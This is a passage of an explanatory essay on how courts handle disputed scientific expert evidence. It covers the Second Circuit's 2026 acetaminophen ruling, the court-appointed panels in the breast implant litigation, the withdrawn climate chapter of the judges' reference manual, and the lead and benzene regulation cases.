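The families offered five experts on general causation. Cote called all the experts in the case "eminently qualified" but excluded the families' five in December 2023. That left the families with no evidence on general causation, and about 550 cases ended in summary judgment for the companies.

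Most of the argument concerned Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health. He did a single Bradford Hill analysis of autism, ADHD and related symptoms because, he reasoned, the two disorders overlap and may share biological causes. Cote objected that the disorders have different diagnostic criteria, and that the families were suing over diagnosed disorders, not over "a deficit in communication or self-regulation". Separate analyses would have made it clearer whether the evidence supported a causal conclusion about either disorder. She also found that Baccarelli had applied several factors unreliably and dismissed studies that didn't support his conclusion.

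Other families, suing only over ADHD, then hired a sixth expert, Roberta Ness, a former dean of public health in Texas, who wrote her analysis with Cote's objections in mind. Cote excluded her too, in July 2024, for failing to deal properly with genetic confounding and for choosing selectively among studies. These families also pointed to past writings by Stephen Faraone, an expert for the companies, who had once coordinated a survey of ADHD research that listed a correlation with acetaminophen. Neither Cote nor the appeals court accepted such remarks as a substitute for a causal analysis.

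### Why three experts returned and two did not

On July 13, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, restored Baccarelli and two other experts. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that the court was deciding how closely a trial judge may examine a qualified expert's conclusions when the expert follows accepted methods on a question scientists are still debating. He wrote that it was not deciding whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD.

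They compared Baccarelli's work with what epidemiologists do outside court. Researchers with no part in the litigation had examined autism and ADHD together and had used studies of symptoms. So had scientists at Johnson & Johnson, one of the defendants. According to a passage that the court at first kept sealed, the company's scientists reviewed a broad group of developmental problems together and counted the use of symptoms as a strength of one study. This made it hard to argue that Baccarelli had invented the approach for the lawsuit.

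The two courts also disagreed about most of the individual Bradford Hill factors.

| Factor | Cote's objection | The appeals court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Most relative risks were between 1 and 2 | Epidemiologists have accepted causes with ratios that low, such as secondhand smoke for lung cancer |
| Consistency | The autism studies had serious limitations and mixed results | Baccarelli acknowledged the limitations and explained why the studies still counted |
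| Specificity | Its absence called for more attention to confounding | Many epidemiologists give this factor little weight |
| Dose-response | No study recorded the actual doses | Researchers in the field use days of use instead |
| Biological plausibility | The proposed mechanisms were only hypotheses | The factor requires a plausible mechanism, not a proven one |

Cote's charge of cherry-picking depended largely on two Norwegian sibling studies of the same population. In 2013, researchers measuring symptoms found an association that persisted when they compared siblings. Gustavson's team measured diagnoses instead and found in 2021 that the association did not persist. Cote said that Baccarelli had treated the two studies differently without explaining why. The appeals court found the explanation in Baccarelli's report, where he argued that sibling comparisons tend to understate real effects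 and doubted that either study showed much about genetic confounding.

A third Norwegian study examined fathers' use of acetaminophen before conception. A father's pills cannot reach the fetus, so if his use also predicts ADHD, something in the family is a more likely explanation than the drug. The researchers found that association. Baccarelli replied that the drug might affect sperm, or that a father's use might reflect the mother's because couples share a medicine cabinet. Cote thought this was speculation to protect his thesis. Calabresi accepted that her doubts were reasonable, but treated the exchange as an ordinary scientific argument for a jury to settle. In his view, an expert who prefers one study to another for a coherent and scientifically plausible reason isn't cherry-picking.

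He also thought Cote had been too strict about the limits of individual studies. One study measured acetaminophen in umbilical cord blood and found more autism among the most exposed third of children than among the least exposed. Cord blood reflects only what the mother took around the time of birth, and the test detected the drug in every sample, which is implausible. Cote called the study largely irrelevant to consistency. Baccarelli answered that false positives would probably have ended up in the low-exposure group and done little to distort the comparison. The appeals court thought a jury could decide how much weight to give the study, since a study that proves nothing by itself can still support one step in a larger argument.

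Eric Hollander, a psychiatrist, returned because his evidence on the overlap between the disorders helped explain Baccarelli's approach. Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist, had a harder case to make because some of his animal studies showed acetaminophen reducing behavior, such as hyperactivity, that it supposedly increases in children. He argued that a change in either direction suggests interference with the developing brain. The court acknowledged that this was counterintuitive but found it reasonable, and noted that he had discussed the contrary evidence. For instance, three of eight laboratory studies had found no damage to nerve cells, and he gave a specific reason for discounting each. One had tested rat cells on their third day in culture, although such cells do not mature until at least the seventh. Still, if an increase and a decrease both support the theory, it is difficult to say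 what result would count against it.

Robert Cabrera, a specialist in birth defects, also used the Bradford Hill factors and found all of them satisfied except specificity. But he didn't explain how much weight each deserved or how they fitted together, so a juror who rejected his view of one factor couldn't have told whether his conclusion still held. The court upheld his exclusion for that reason. The families had some evidence that scientists don't always treat such weighing as mandatory, which makes the ruling a little hard to reconcile with the court's reliance on scientific practice when it restored Baccarelli's testimony.

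The other expert who remained excluded, the pharmacy professor Stan Louie, had made more definite errors. He said that three studies had found double the risk of diagnosed autism and ADHD after more than 28 days of use. But two had examined ADHD and not autism, and the third had measured developmental outcomes, not diagnoses. Louie then concluded that the risk doubled at 28 days. The studies had only compared women who took none of the drug with all those who took it for about four weeks or longer, potentially for all 280 days of pregnancy. If 80% of the longer-term users faced no extra risk and the other 20% faced six times the usual risk, the average would still be double. The court found too great an "analytical gap", in *Joiner*'s phrase, between the studies and his threshold.

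### Does the ruling weaken the 2023 amendment?

Drug and Device Law Blog's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), written from the defense side, argues that the decision does not follow the text of Rule 702. The appeals court quoted the amended rule's language on the burden of proof but, according to the blog, never returned to it. In the blog's view, the court asked only whether epidemiologists use Baccarelli's methods, although the rule also required it to ask whether his data were sufficient and whether combining these two disorders was reliable in this case.

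The court cited examples of scientists who analyze several outcomes together. Schachtman writes in Tortini that none of the reviews of combined outcomes reached a causal conclusion, and that one of the papers may not have combined outcomes. If he is right, the examples show that researchers review related conditions together, but not that they infer causation that way. He also thinks the court confused a weak association that turns out to be causal with a strong one. Scientists accept that radon in homes causes lung cancer, even though the relative risk is only about 1.2, because the other evidence is good. The court also described one study's associations as uniformly positive, but the lowest was 1.03, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.29, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

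These are good reasons to doubt Baccarelli's conclusion, and the point about combined outcomes also counts against admitting it. But the critics go too far when they suggest that the court ignored how he applied his methods. It discussed his handling of individual studies at length, and it upheld the exclusion of two other experts because of how they had applied their methods. The critics have a stronger complaint that the appeals court gave the trial judge too little discretion. The court called Cote's analysis thorough but repeatedly rejected her reading of the studies, which is close to what it accused her of doing to the scientists.

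Defenders of the decision reply that a judge's discretion does not include choosing the winner of an ongoing scientific dispute. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads the decision as limiting overzealous screening and confirming that the 2023 amendment was not a fundamental change. Defenders can also cite the rules committee's distinction between reliability and correctness. In a footnote, Calabresi told trial judges to take a hard look at how experts apply their methods without ruling on how persuasive the experts are, and conceded that this is "easier said than done". Three epidemiologists filed a brief supporting the families, while the US Chamber of Commerce and Lawyers for Civil Justice supported the companies.

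A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had instead emphasized the judge's duty to screen experts. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), Peter Engilis blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his blood cancer. His expert used a common method in which a doctor lists the possible causes of a patient's disease and eliminates them one by one. The trial judge excluded the expert for having no adequate basis to rule out obesity, one of the possible causes. The Ninth Circuit agreed, saying that the law does not presume experts should be admitted and that judges must make sure the party offering one has met its burden before the jury hears the testimony.

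The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Engilis's expert testified about specific causation and had left a gap in his own method, much as Louie had. Baccarelli testified about general causation, and he had answered most of the weaknesses Cote identified with reasons that some other scientists would accept. It is harder to say what a judge should do when an expert's reasons are respectable but weak. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge who is left unsure whether the testimony is reliable must exclude it. The Second Circuit quoted the same rule, but a trial judge in New York who reads *Rutledge* may well hesitate to exclude an expert who has an answer to every objection.

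### Back to the trial judge

In September 2026, Kenvue, which now makes Tylenol, and several retailers asked the Second Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the ruling improperly restricted the trial court's "gatekeeping role" (Law360, *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits*). The court refused in October (Law360, *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*). The companies have 90 days from the refusal to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, so the deadline falls in January 2027.

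The revived cases, which number more than 500 according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026), return to Cote. The appeals court left Cote to reconsider Ness's testimony and did not decide whether the families have enough evidence to reach trial once the companies' experts are taken into account. It suggested that Cote might invite both sides to address newer research, which would include the Swedish sibling study published four months after she excluded the first five experts.

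Baccarelli's later statements will probably come up as well. In 2025 he and several colleagues published a review, based partly on his work for the lawsuit, in which they called a causal link plausible but did not claim to have established one. That September, the White House announced new guidance against the drug, and the FDA's commissioner wrote to doctors that its use in pregnancy "may be associated" with autism and ADHD. According to Tortini, Baccarelli said publicly at the time that causation had not been established. His report to the court had said that the evidence supported a finding of causation. Schachtman calls this duplicity, but a more charitable reading is that scientists often want more certainty before announcing a cause than a civil court requires. The appeals judges considered only the evidence that had been before Cote, but a jury could hear about the difference between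 his statements on cross-examination.

The families will then have to prove specific causation, which the parties had agreed to leave until later. A pooled analysis of six European studies found a relative risk for autism of 1.19. By the formula Kozinski used in the Bendectin case, that means a 16% chance that acetaminophen caused an exposed child's autism. A study of ADHD that measured the drug in newborns' first stools found a ratio of 2.43, which gives 59%, but it did not control for genetics. In a state that requires a doubled risk, a family could lose an autism case even if the jury accepted Baccarelli's whole argument about autism.

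## Silicone breast implants: neutral panels as an answer to rival experts

Both sides in the acetaminophen litigation chose their own experts, and the judges had to decide whose reasons were good enough. American judges can also appoint experts themselves, though they seldom do. In CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center recalled that when his team began studying the practice in 1990, it found far more articles recommending it than actual appointments. A few years later, two federal judges tried it on a large scale after thousands of women had sued over silicone breast implants.

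### Verdicts before studies

Surgeons began using silicone gel implants in the early 1960s, and by the early 1990s roughly a million American women had them. The gel can leak. Some women with implants developed connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and doctors published reports of individual cases. Nobody had yet compared large numbers of women with and without implants.

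Juries began deciding cases before that comparison was made. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million against Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer. Another jury there awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million in December 1991, and a year later a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million against a subsidiary of Bristol-Myers Squibb. Between the last two verdicts, the FDA limited gel implants to clinical studies because the makers had not shown that they were safe, as the law required. The agency had not found that the implants caused disease, but many women took the decision as confirmation of their fears.

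Lawsuits against Dow Corning rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to more than 19,000 three years later. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement. About 440,000 women filed claims, far more than the money could cover, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

As with Bendectin, coincidence alone would produce many such cases. In *Science on Trial* (1996), Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, estimated about 10,000 among a million women. The first good comparison, by Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, appeared in June 1994, after the settlement. Five of 749 women with implants had developed a connective tissue disease, the same rate as the 10 of 1,498 women without them. But with so few cases, the study could not rule out almost a tripling of the risk.

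Larger studies narrowed the range. Jorge Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues (1995) found no increase in risk among 87,501 nurses. Charles Hennekens and colleagues (1996) surveyed about 395,000 women working in health care and found an increased risk, with a relative risk of 1.24, but they relied on the women's own reports of their diagnoses. Even if implants caused all of that increase, the probability of causation would be only 19% under the formula from the Bendectin case.

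### Four advisers in Oregon

Judge Robert Jones had about 70 implant cases to try in Oregon, and the manufacturers had filed 25 motions to exclude the women's experts. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) reports that he asked a medical professor, his first cousin, to find neutral scientists to help him with the motions. The lawyers did not object to the professor, but several later complained that they had little say in the choice of scientists.

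The search began with about 75 names, but many toxicologists and immunologists had worked for the manufacturers. A prominent local rheumatologist had written in the newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most other rheumatologists in Oregon had endorsed the article. Jones eventually chose an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a biochemist and a rheumatologist from Seattle. He made them technical advisers instead of witnesses so that they would not have to testify at trial.

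After a four-day hearing with both sides' experts, Jones asked the advisers in writing whether each of the women's experts had used reliable data and accepted methods, and whether these supported the expert's conclusion. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion about cause if the epidemiology was missing or inconclusive.

The advisers wrote separate reports and did not entirely agree. Three found little scientific support for the opinions of the women's experts. The epidemiologist thought the women's epidemiologists had generally reasoned as people in their field do. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, partly because none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a relative risk high enough to prove causation under Oregon law. The adviser could judge whether their reasoning was scientifically respectable, but how much risk a plaintiff had to show was a legal question.

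Three days after receiving the reports, Jones let the lawyers question the advisers, though only about the science. One adviser had accepted the job on Jones's assurance that there would be no such hearing. The process took about four months and cost $76,000, which the two sides shared. In December 1996 Jones excluded all the testimony linking implants to connective tissue and autoimmune disease. One plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted by Kaye, complained that Jones was "playing super scientist or super-juror".

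### The national panel

Jones suspended his final judgment until a second panel had reported. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was managing the federal implant cases before trial, eventually more than 27,000 of them. When a manufacturer suggested a panel in 1994, he declined because it would be expensive and the science was changing quickly. In 1996 the women's lawyers asked for one because they feared that panels like Jones's would end their cases one court at a time. This time the manufacturers objected. Pointer wondered in a footnote whether the companies, like Br'er Rabbit, were objecting to something they wanted.

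A selection committee of six spent months telephoning hundreds of scientists. It excluded anyone who had studied the effects of implants, had significant ties to a manufacturer or had taken a public position on the dispute. Candidates also had to certify in writing that they had no conflicts of interest. One candidate reported none by telephone, but later revealed having testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee, and declined to sign. The committee chose Betty Diamond in immunology, Barbara Hulka in epidemiology, Nancy Kerkvliet in toxicology and Peter Tugwell in rheumatology, all of whom had declined at least once.

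The strict neutrality rules excluded the people who knew most about implants, so the members had to learn the subject from more than 35 feet of documents. That was probably a reasonable tradeoff here, because a good epidemiologist can judge a study of implants without ever having done one. In a smaller field, where nearly everyone competent has already taken a position, the same rules might leave nobody to appoint.

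Pointer asked the four panel members how far existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue disease, unusual forms of it, or immune problems. He also asked whether other qualified people could reach the opposite conclusion and have their colleagues see it as legitimate disagreement. Some of the manufacturers' lawyers found the second question unclear and thought it required the members to criticize other scientists in a way they normally would not.

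In November 1998 the members reported that there was no such basis. Hulka found no association between implants and connective tissue diseases, whether considered separately or together. Kerkvliet reached a similar conclusion from the animal experiments. Diamond and Tugwell found many of the studies badly designed. In some, researchers had not verified the women's symptoms or did not know whether the symptoms began before surgery. Many of the complaints are also common among women without implants.

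One of the women's lawyers objected that Pointer had told the members to apply their own fields' standard of proof, which is stricter than a civil court's. A looser standard would have changed little in this case. In 2000, Hulka and two colleagues published a pooled analysis in which the relative risk for all definite connective tissue diseases was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.04), far below a doubled risk.

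### Cross-examining neutral experts

Unlike Jones's advisers, Pointer's four scientists were witnesses, and some were surprised by what this involved. In February 1999 each side had up to three hours to question each of them. Pointer ruled that they must hand over their notes, including those in the margins of articles.

The women's lawyers discovered that one member had asked a manufacturer for money to support a conference unrelated to implants. They asked Pointer to disqualify the member and withdraw the whole report. He refused, finding the member's work objective and the instructions about such contacts ambiguous, but he allowed a lengthy cross-examination on the subject. The court then filmed eight days of testimony for judges across the country to use. Technicians were still editing the tapes in March 2001. By then, according to Hooper and colleagues, the report had apparently encouraged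 many of the remaining parties to settle.

The panel took three years and cost almost $1 million, mostly public money. The parties also paid more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the four scientists. The total comes to about $80 for each of the 27,000 cases. The Oregon panel cost much less overall, but about $1,100 for each of its 70 cases. A panel therefore makes sense when thousands of people raise the same question, but very little sense for a dispute like Joiner's. Hooper and colleagues advise judges to use one only in extraordinary cases. A standing body, such as the EU's scientific panel on AI, can spread the cost of recruiting over many questions.

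### What the panels could not settle

In June 1999 a 13-member committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, published *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants*. It worked as an ordinary scientific committee, without cross-examination by lawyers, and it also found no convincing evidence that implants cause connective tissue disease. Three groups using different procedures had now reached nearly the same conclusion. But they had reviewed mostly the same studies, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

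The committee also examined local complications, which Pointer had told his panel to leave out, and concluded that they were the main danger. Implants rupture, scar tissue tightens around them, and many women need further operations. A woman could therefore have an injury from her implants even though the national panel had found against her on the disease that dominated the litigation.

Health agencies have since accepted that implants, mainly textured ones, can cause a rare lymphoma. Abdulla Watad and colleagues (2018) also found that Israeli women with implants were about 22% more likely to have an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder than similar women without them. This kind of study can't easily rule out other differences between the two groups, and a 22% increase would still fall far short of what Oregon law required. But the later findings are a reason to treat a panel's report as a summary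 of the evidence available when it was written.

In *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, Jasanoff objects that appointed panels ignore how scientific evidence comes to be produced. Timing mattered a great deal in this litigation because manufacturers had sold implants for almost thirty years without paying for good studies of their long-term effects. A neutral panel in 1991 could only have reported that there was hardly any evidence to review. Under the usual burden of proof, the companies that had failed to collect that evidence would then have won.

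### Three other designs

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a "science court", and a presidential task force he chaired worked out the details in 1976. Scientists on each side of a public controversy would argue their case and cross-examine one another before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields. The panel would publish findings of fact and leave policy to elected officials.

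Facts and policy are hard to separate. A panel that declares a chemical "not shown to be harmful" has already decided how much proof to demand, which is a policy question. The panel could avoid some of this problem by publishing probabilities, but someone would still have to choose the questions. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on the terms and the court was never held.

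Australian judges let the parties choose their experts but change how those experts testify. The rival experts first meet without lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence together, which lawyers call "hot tubbing". The judge leads a discussion of the points in dispute, and the experts may question each other directly. Experts are less likely to exaggerate when a knowledgeable colleague is sitting beside them, and the judge quickly learns which disagreements matter.

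Hot tubbing works best when both experts are fairly typical of their field. If 95 specialists out of 100 hold one view and five hold the other, each side can still call one expert, and the judge sees an even split. A confident speaker may also seem more convincing than a careful one, which was Brewer's objection to judging experts by their manner.

Cheng's consensus rule directly addresses the false impression that experts are evenly split, because a witness's private theory would have no value as evidence, however well the witness presented it. Professional bodies' statements and systematic reviews would become the main exhibits. The rule would have given a quick and correct answer on Bendectin.

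Cheng's rule is less helpful when a field has no settled belief, or when outsiders can't easily tell what the field believes. In October 1995 the American College of Rheumatology stated that there was "compelling evidence" that implants carried no demonstrable additional risk of connective tissue disease. The following year the college asked some specialists, including Diamond, to reexamine the statement. They recommended adding that more information could be expected about non-traditional diseases, and the college declined. A court applying Cheng's rule in 1996 would have seen the official statement but might never have learned that the college's own reviewers wanted to qualify it. In 1991, before the main studies, rheumatologists had no collective view worth reporting. Cheng could reasonably answer that a plaintiff should lose when nobody knows whether a product causes harm, though this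 again favors a company that has left its product unstudied.

### A reference manual in dispute

Lawyers could question Pointer's four scientists, but judges also get scientific advice that nobody cross-examines. The main source is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the handbook that contains the National Academies chapter on expert testimony. The Academies produce it with the Federal Judicial Center. The fourth edition, published in December 2025, included a new 90-page chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, both affiliated with Columbia University.

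On January 29, 2026, while cities, counties and states were suing oil companies over climate change, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the center to withdraw the chapter. They said its authors had offered "conclusive opinions on matters of serious dispute", such as that humans have "unequivocally warmed the climate", had consulted no one who disagreed with them, and had ignored a 2025 Department of Energy report by five critics of mainstream climate science. On February 6 the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in a single sentence that the center had omitted the chapter, without giving reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

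In *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*, Wentz and Horton (2026) answered that they had presented only the human cause of climate change as settled, reported varying degrees of confidence about everything else, and taken no position on whether climate change had caused any particular injury. The Energy Department's five authors had met in secret and published without peer review, and a federal judge had ruled that the administration broke the law when it set up the group. General acceptance is one of the *Daubert* factors, which counters the complaint that judges should not consider scientific consensus.

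The authors have a much stronger argument than their critics on the science. A handbook that treated the cause of global warming as an open question would mislead the judges who use it. The critics' objection to how the Academies chose the authors is stronger than their objection to the science. Both authors are affiliated with a Columbia center for climate change law, and Wentz has written in favor of holding fossil fuel companies accountable. Pointer's selection committee would have rejected anyone with comparable ties to a side in the implant cases.

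Two legal experts interviewed in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) thought the choice of authors was normal. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, saw no difference between these authors and a writer on medical testimony who belongs to a health law institute. David Faigman, a law school dean, said specialists write the chapters and other specialists review them. The president of the National Academy of Sciences said judges and scientists had reviewed this chapter anonymously.

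The political scientist Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, reports that more than 40% of the text's sections on linking extreme weather to climate change came from a 2020 law review article. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing oil companies. Pielke calls this ghost authorship. That seems too strong, because Wentz and Horton co-authored the article, and a footnote said that they had adapted and excerpted their earlier work, as Pielke acknowledges in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*. But a judge reading the footnote would not have learned about Burger's connection to the lawsuits, the kind of interest that the implant committee's form was meant to uncover.

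The Academies kept the chapter online longer than the center did. In a letter published by the Nebraska Attorney General (2026), 21 attorneys general urged them in February to remove it too, but they left it up. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that Republican officials then asked the administration to cut off the Academies' federal money, and that President Trump ordered officials in July to examine their funding. On August 7 the National Academy of Sciences took the chapter down pending an independent review. It said in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (National Academies, 2026) that the review was about its own procedures and "not about the validity of climate science".

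The timing makes it hard to tell how much the academy was responding to the criticism and how much to the threat. Later that month the House Oversight Committee (2026) told the academy's president that the review might be a "performative whitewashing". A spokesperson had said the review should be finished by the fall, but the academy did not announce that it had begun until October 15, and it has not yet published a result. Meanwhile, judges hearing climate cases have no chapter on the subject in either official version of the manual.

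## Leaded gasoline, benzene and food additives: who must prove what

The women who sued over breast implants had to prove that the implants had made them ill. Between 1958 and 1970 Congress passed three safety laws that assign the burden of proof differently, and judges had to apply each one while qualified experts disagreed.

| Product | What somebody must show | Who must show it | If qualified experts are divided |
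|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in gasoline | That it "will endanger" public health | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The agency may restrict it or leave it alone |
| Benzene in workplaces | That current exposure poses a significant risk | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | The agency may act only if its evidence supports that finding |
| New food additives | That the additive is safe | The manufacturer | The manufacturer needs approval before selling it |

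### Lead from car exhaust

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. By the mid-1970s, about 90% of American gasoline contained it, and exhaust produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in large amounts. Doctors could see symptoms at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and sometimes at 50 or 60. But people also swallowed lead in food, and some small children ate flakes of old paint, so it was hard to tell how much harm the exhaust did. Researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, because everyone breathed the air.

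In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the appeals court decision on that order, sets out the agency's evidence. Part of it was arithmetic. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer who swallowed 600 micrograms of lead a day, of which the body absorbs about a tenth, had reached a blood level of 40, which the EPA treated as a warning level. So absorbing 60 micrograms a day was enough to get there. An ordinary diet supplies 20 to 30 of those. A person who breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it will take in the rest if the air contains 5 micrograms per cubic meter:

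20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30 micrograms a day.

Parts of several large cities had air like that.

Two small experiments supported the calculation. In one, researchers kept a man in a controlled unit for 160 days and put traceable forms of lead in his food to distinguish the lead he ate from the lead he breathed. With 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air, he absorbed about 15 micrograms a day from breathing, compared with the 12 predicted by the EPA's formula. Airborne lead made up 28% of the lead in his blood. These results came from only one man, and the researchers had only preliminary results from a second.

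The population studies gave less consistent results. In one study of seven cities, New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood, and the lead companies took this as evidence that airborne lead hardly mattered. The EPA answered that diets vary between cities and that nobody had measured them. Within a single city, people exposed to more airborne lead did have more in their blood.

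The EPA also thought that toddlers were swallowing lead in street dust. Dust in residential parts of cities averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200, and about half of children between one and three eat things that aren't food. A scientist at Ethyl, which made lead additives, tested the idea on eight children whom doctors suspected of having absorbed too much lead. He looked in their feces for an isotope that is more common in fallout dust than in paint, and found no more of it than in other children. The EPA objected that he hadn't measured how much of the isotope the children got from food and air, and that eight children were too few to represent the rest. In Newark, children who lived within 100 feet of a busy road had more lead in their blood than those who lived farther away.

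A good lawyer could find fault with every one of these studies. A panel of three judges first struck the rule down, two to one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they ruled that the EPA had to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

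### What "endanger" allows

The full court reinstated the rule in 1976 by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion depended heavily on the word "endanger" in the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Ethyl argued that this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Wright answered that a hurricane endangers a town even if the town escapes without damage. Elsewhere in the act, Congress had required an "adverse effect" before the EPA could act, so it could have required actual harm here too. He also refused to require any fixed probability of harm, because danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of a grave harm can therefore justify action, much as in the formula that compares how bad the two possible mistakes would be.

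The companies also wanted the EPA to judge lead from exhaust by itself, without counting lead from food and paint. Suppose exhaust and food each put 30 micrograms of lead in a child's blood, and that 30 is safe but 60 is dangerous. On the companies' reading, the EPA could not regulate the exhaust, and by the same logic no one could regulate the food.

Wright looked only for a rational basis in the evidence, not for proof that the EPA was right or even more likely right than wrong. He accepted "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". Robert Joiner's experts later tried the same weight-of-evidence reasoning in his lawsuit over PCBs, without success. Wright conceded that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision on the same record of more than 10,000 pages, so when the experts disagreed, the decision was up to the EPA's administrator.

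Two judges in the majority disagreed about how judges without scientific training should review such a decision. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to weigh scientific evidence. He wanted them to focus on procedure, checking whether the agency had disclosed its evidence, let critics answer it and explained its reasoning. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to recognize an unreasonable decision, because they could not really review what they did not understand. The Supreme Court weakened Bazelon's approach two years later, when it ruled in *Vermont Yankee* that judges may not impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires.

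### The government scientists who disagreed

In dissent, Judge Malcolm Wilkey pointed out that other government agencies, as well as the industry, had opposed the EPA. The White House science office found the EPA's position "unsupported by the evidence". The Commerce Department called it "largely conjectural". A senior official at the health department complained that the EPA had already decided to remove lead for other reasons and was now looking for a health hazard to justify doing it sooner. (Lead ruins catalytic converters, and the EPA had a separate rule on that.) Every department that commented on the first two versions of the EPA's health analysis opposed its conclusions. None commented on the third, which the EPA finished under a court order to decide within 30 days and published with the final rule.

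A judge who sided with the majority of federal departments would have kept lead in gasoline, though the balance was slightly less one-sided than Wilkey suggested. The Interior Department cited a National Academy of Sciences report against the EPA, but the same report estimated that lead dust could contribute to poisoning in city children. The Commerce Department also had industry interests to protect, but the health department's objections are harder to discount.

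Reducing lead in gasoline then produced evidence that nobody could have gathered in advance. A national health survey collected blood samples between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead in gasoline was falling. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average blood lead level had dropped by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter (nearly the same unit the court used), and that it had closely tracked the amount of lead in gasoline. The EPA cut the limit sharply again in 1985, as Judge Silberman recounted in a later case, and lead disappeared from ordinary car fuel by 1996. James Pirkle and colleagues (1994) found that the average blood level had fallen to 2.8 by about 1990. Food companies had also stopped soldering cans with lead, so the change in gasoline doesn't explain the whole decline.

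Researchers meanwhile found that lead harms children's intelligence at levels far below 40 micrograms per deciliter of blood. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses 3.5 to identify children with unusually high exposure. The EPA had been outnumbered within the government but was right about the danger, and if anything its warning level was much too high. One case can't show how often an outnumbered agency is right, but here, waiting for the firm proof the companies demanded would have exposed more children to harmful levels of lead.

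### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

Benzene is a common industrial solvent and an ingredient of gasoline. By the 1970s scientists agreed that heavy exposure could cause leukemia. They disagreed about exposures below 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, the legal limit in American workplaces since 1971. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

OSHA's general policy for carcinogens was to presume that no amount was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and then to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the new benzene limit, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was feasible, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. In effect, employers had to prove that 10 ppm was safe.

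The evidence of harm from low levels of benzene was thin. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when only 0.2 would be expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers warned that all three had probably worked with other possible carcinogens, and they had found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most one leukemia death and one other cancer death every six years. OSHA did not accept this calculation, but said it couldn't produce its own estimate. It did estimate that reducing exposure for about 35,000 workers would cost about $266 million in equipment and $34 million a year afterwards.

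The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980, by five votes to four. *Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* opens with a remark Justice Stevens made to one of the lawyers during oral argument: "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result". Justice Stevens (1980) still wrote the main opinion against OSHA in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. It was a plurality opinion, meaning that it had more support than any other on the winning side but not a majority. Four justices agreed with its central reasoning, and the fifth vote came from Justice Rehnquist, who thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic choice about safety to the agency.

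Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, because people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that, more likely than not, the current level posed a significant risk and the change would reduce it. Otherwise, OSHA could impose enormous costs at any level of exposure based on expert testimony that a substance was probably a carcinogen, no matter how many other experts thought the risk trivial.

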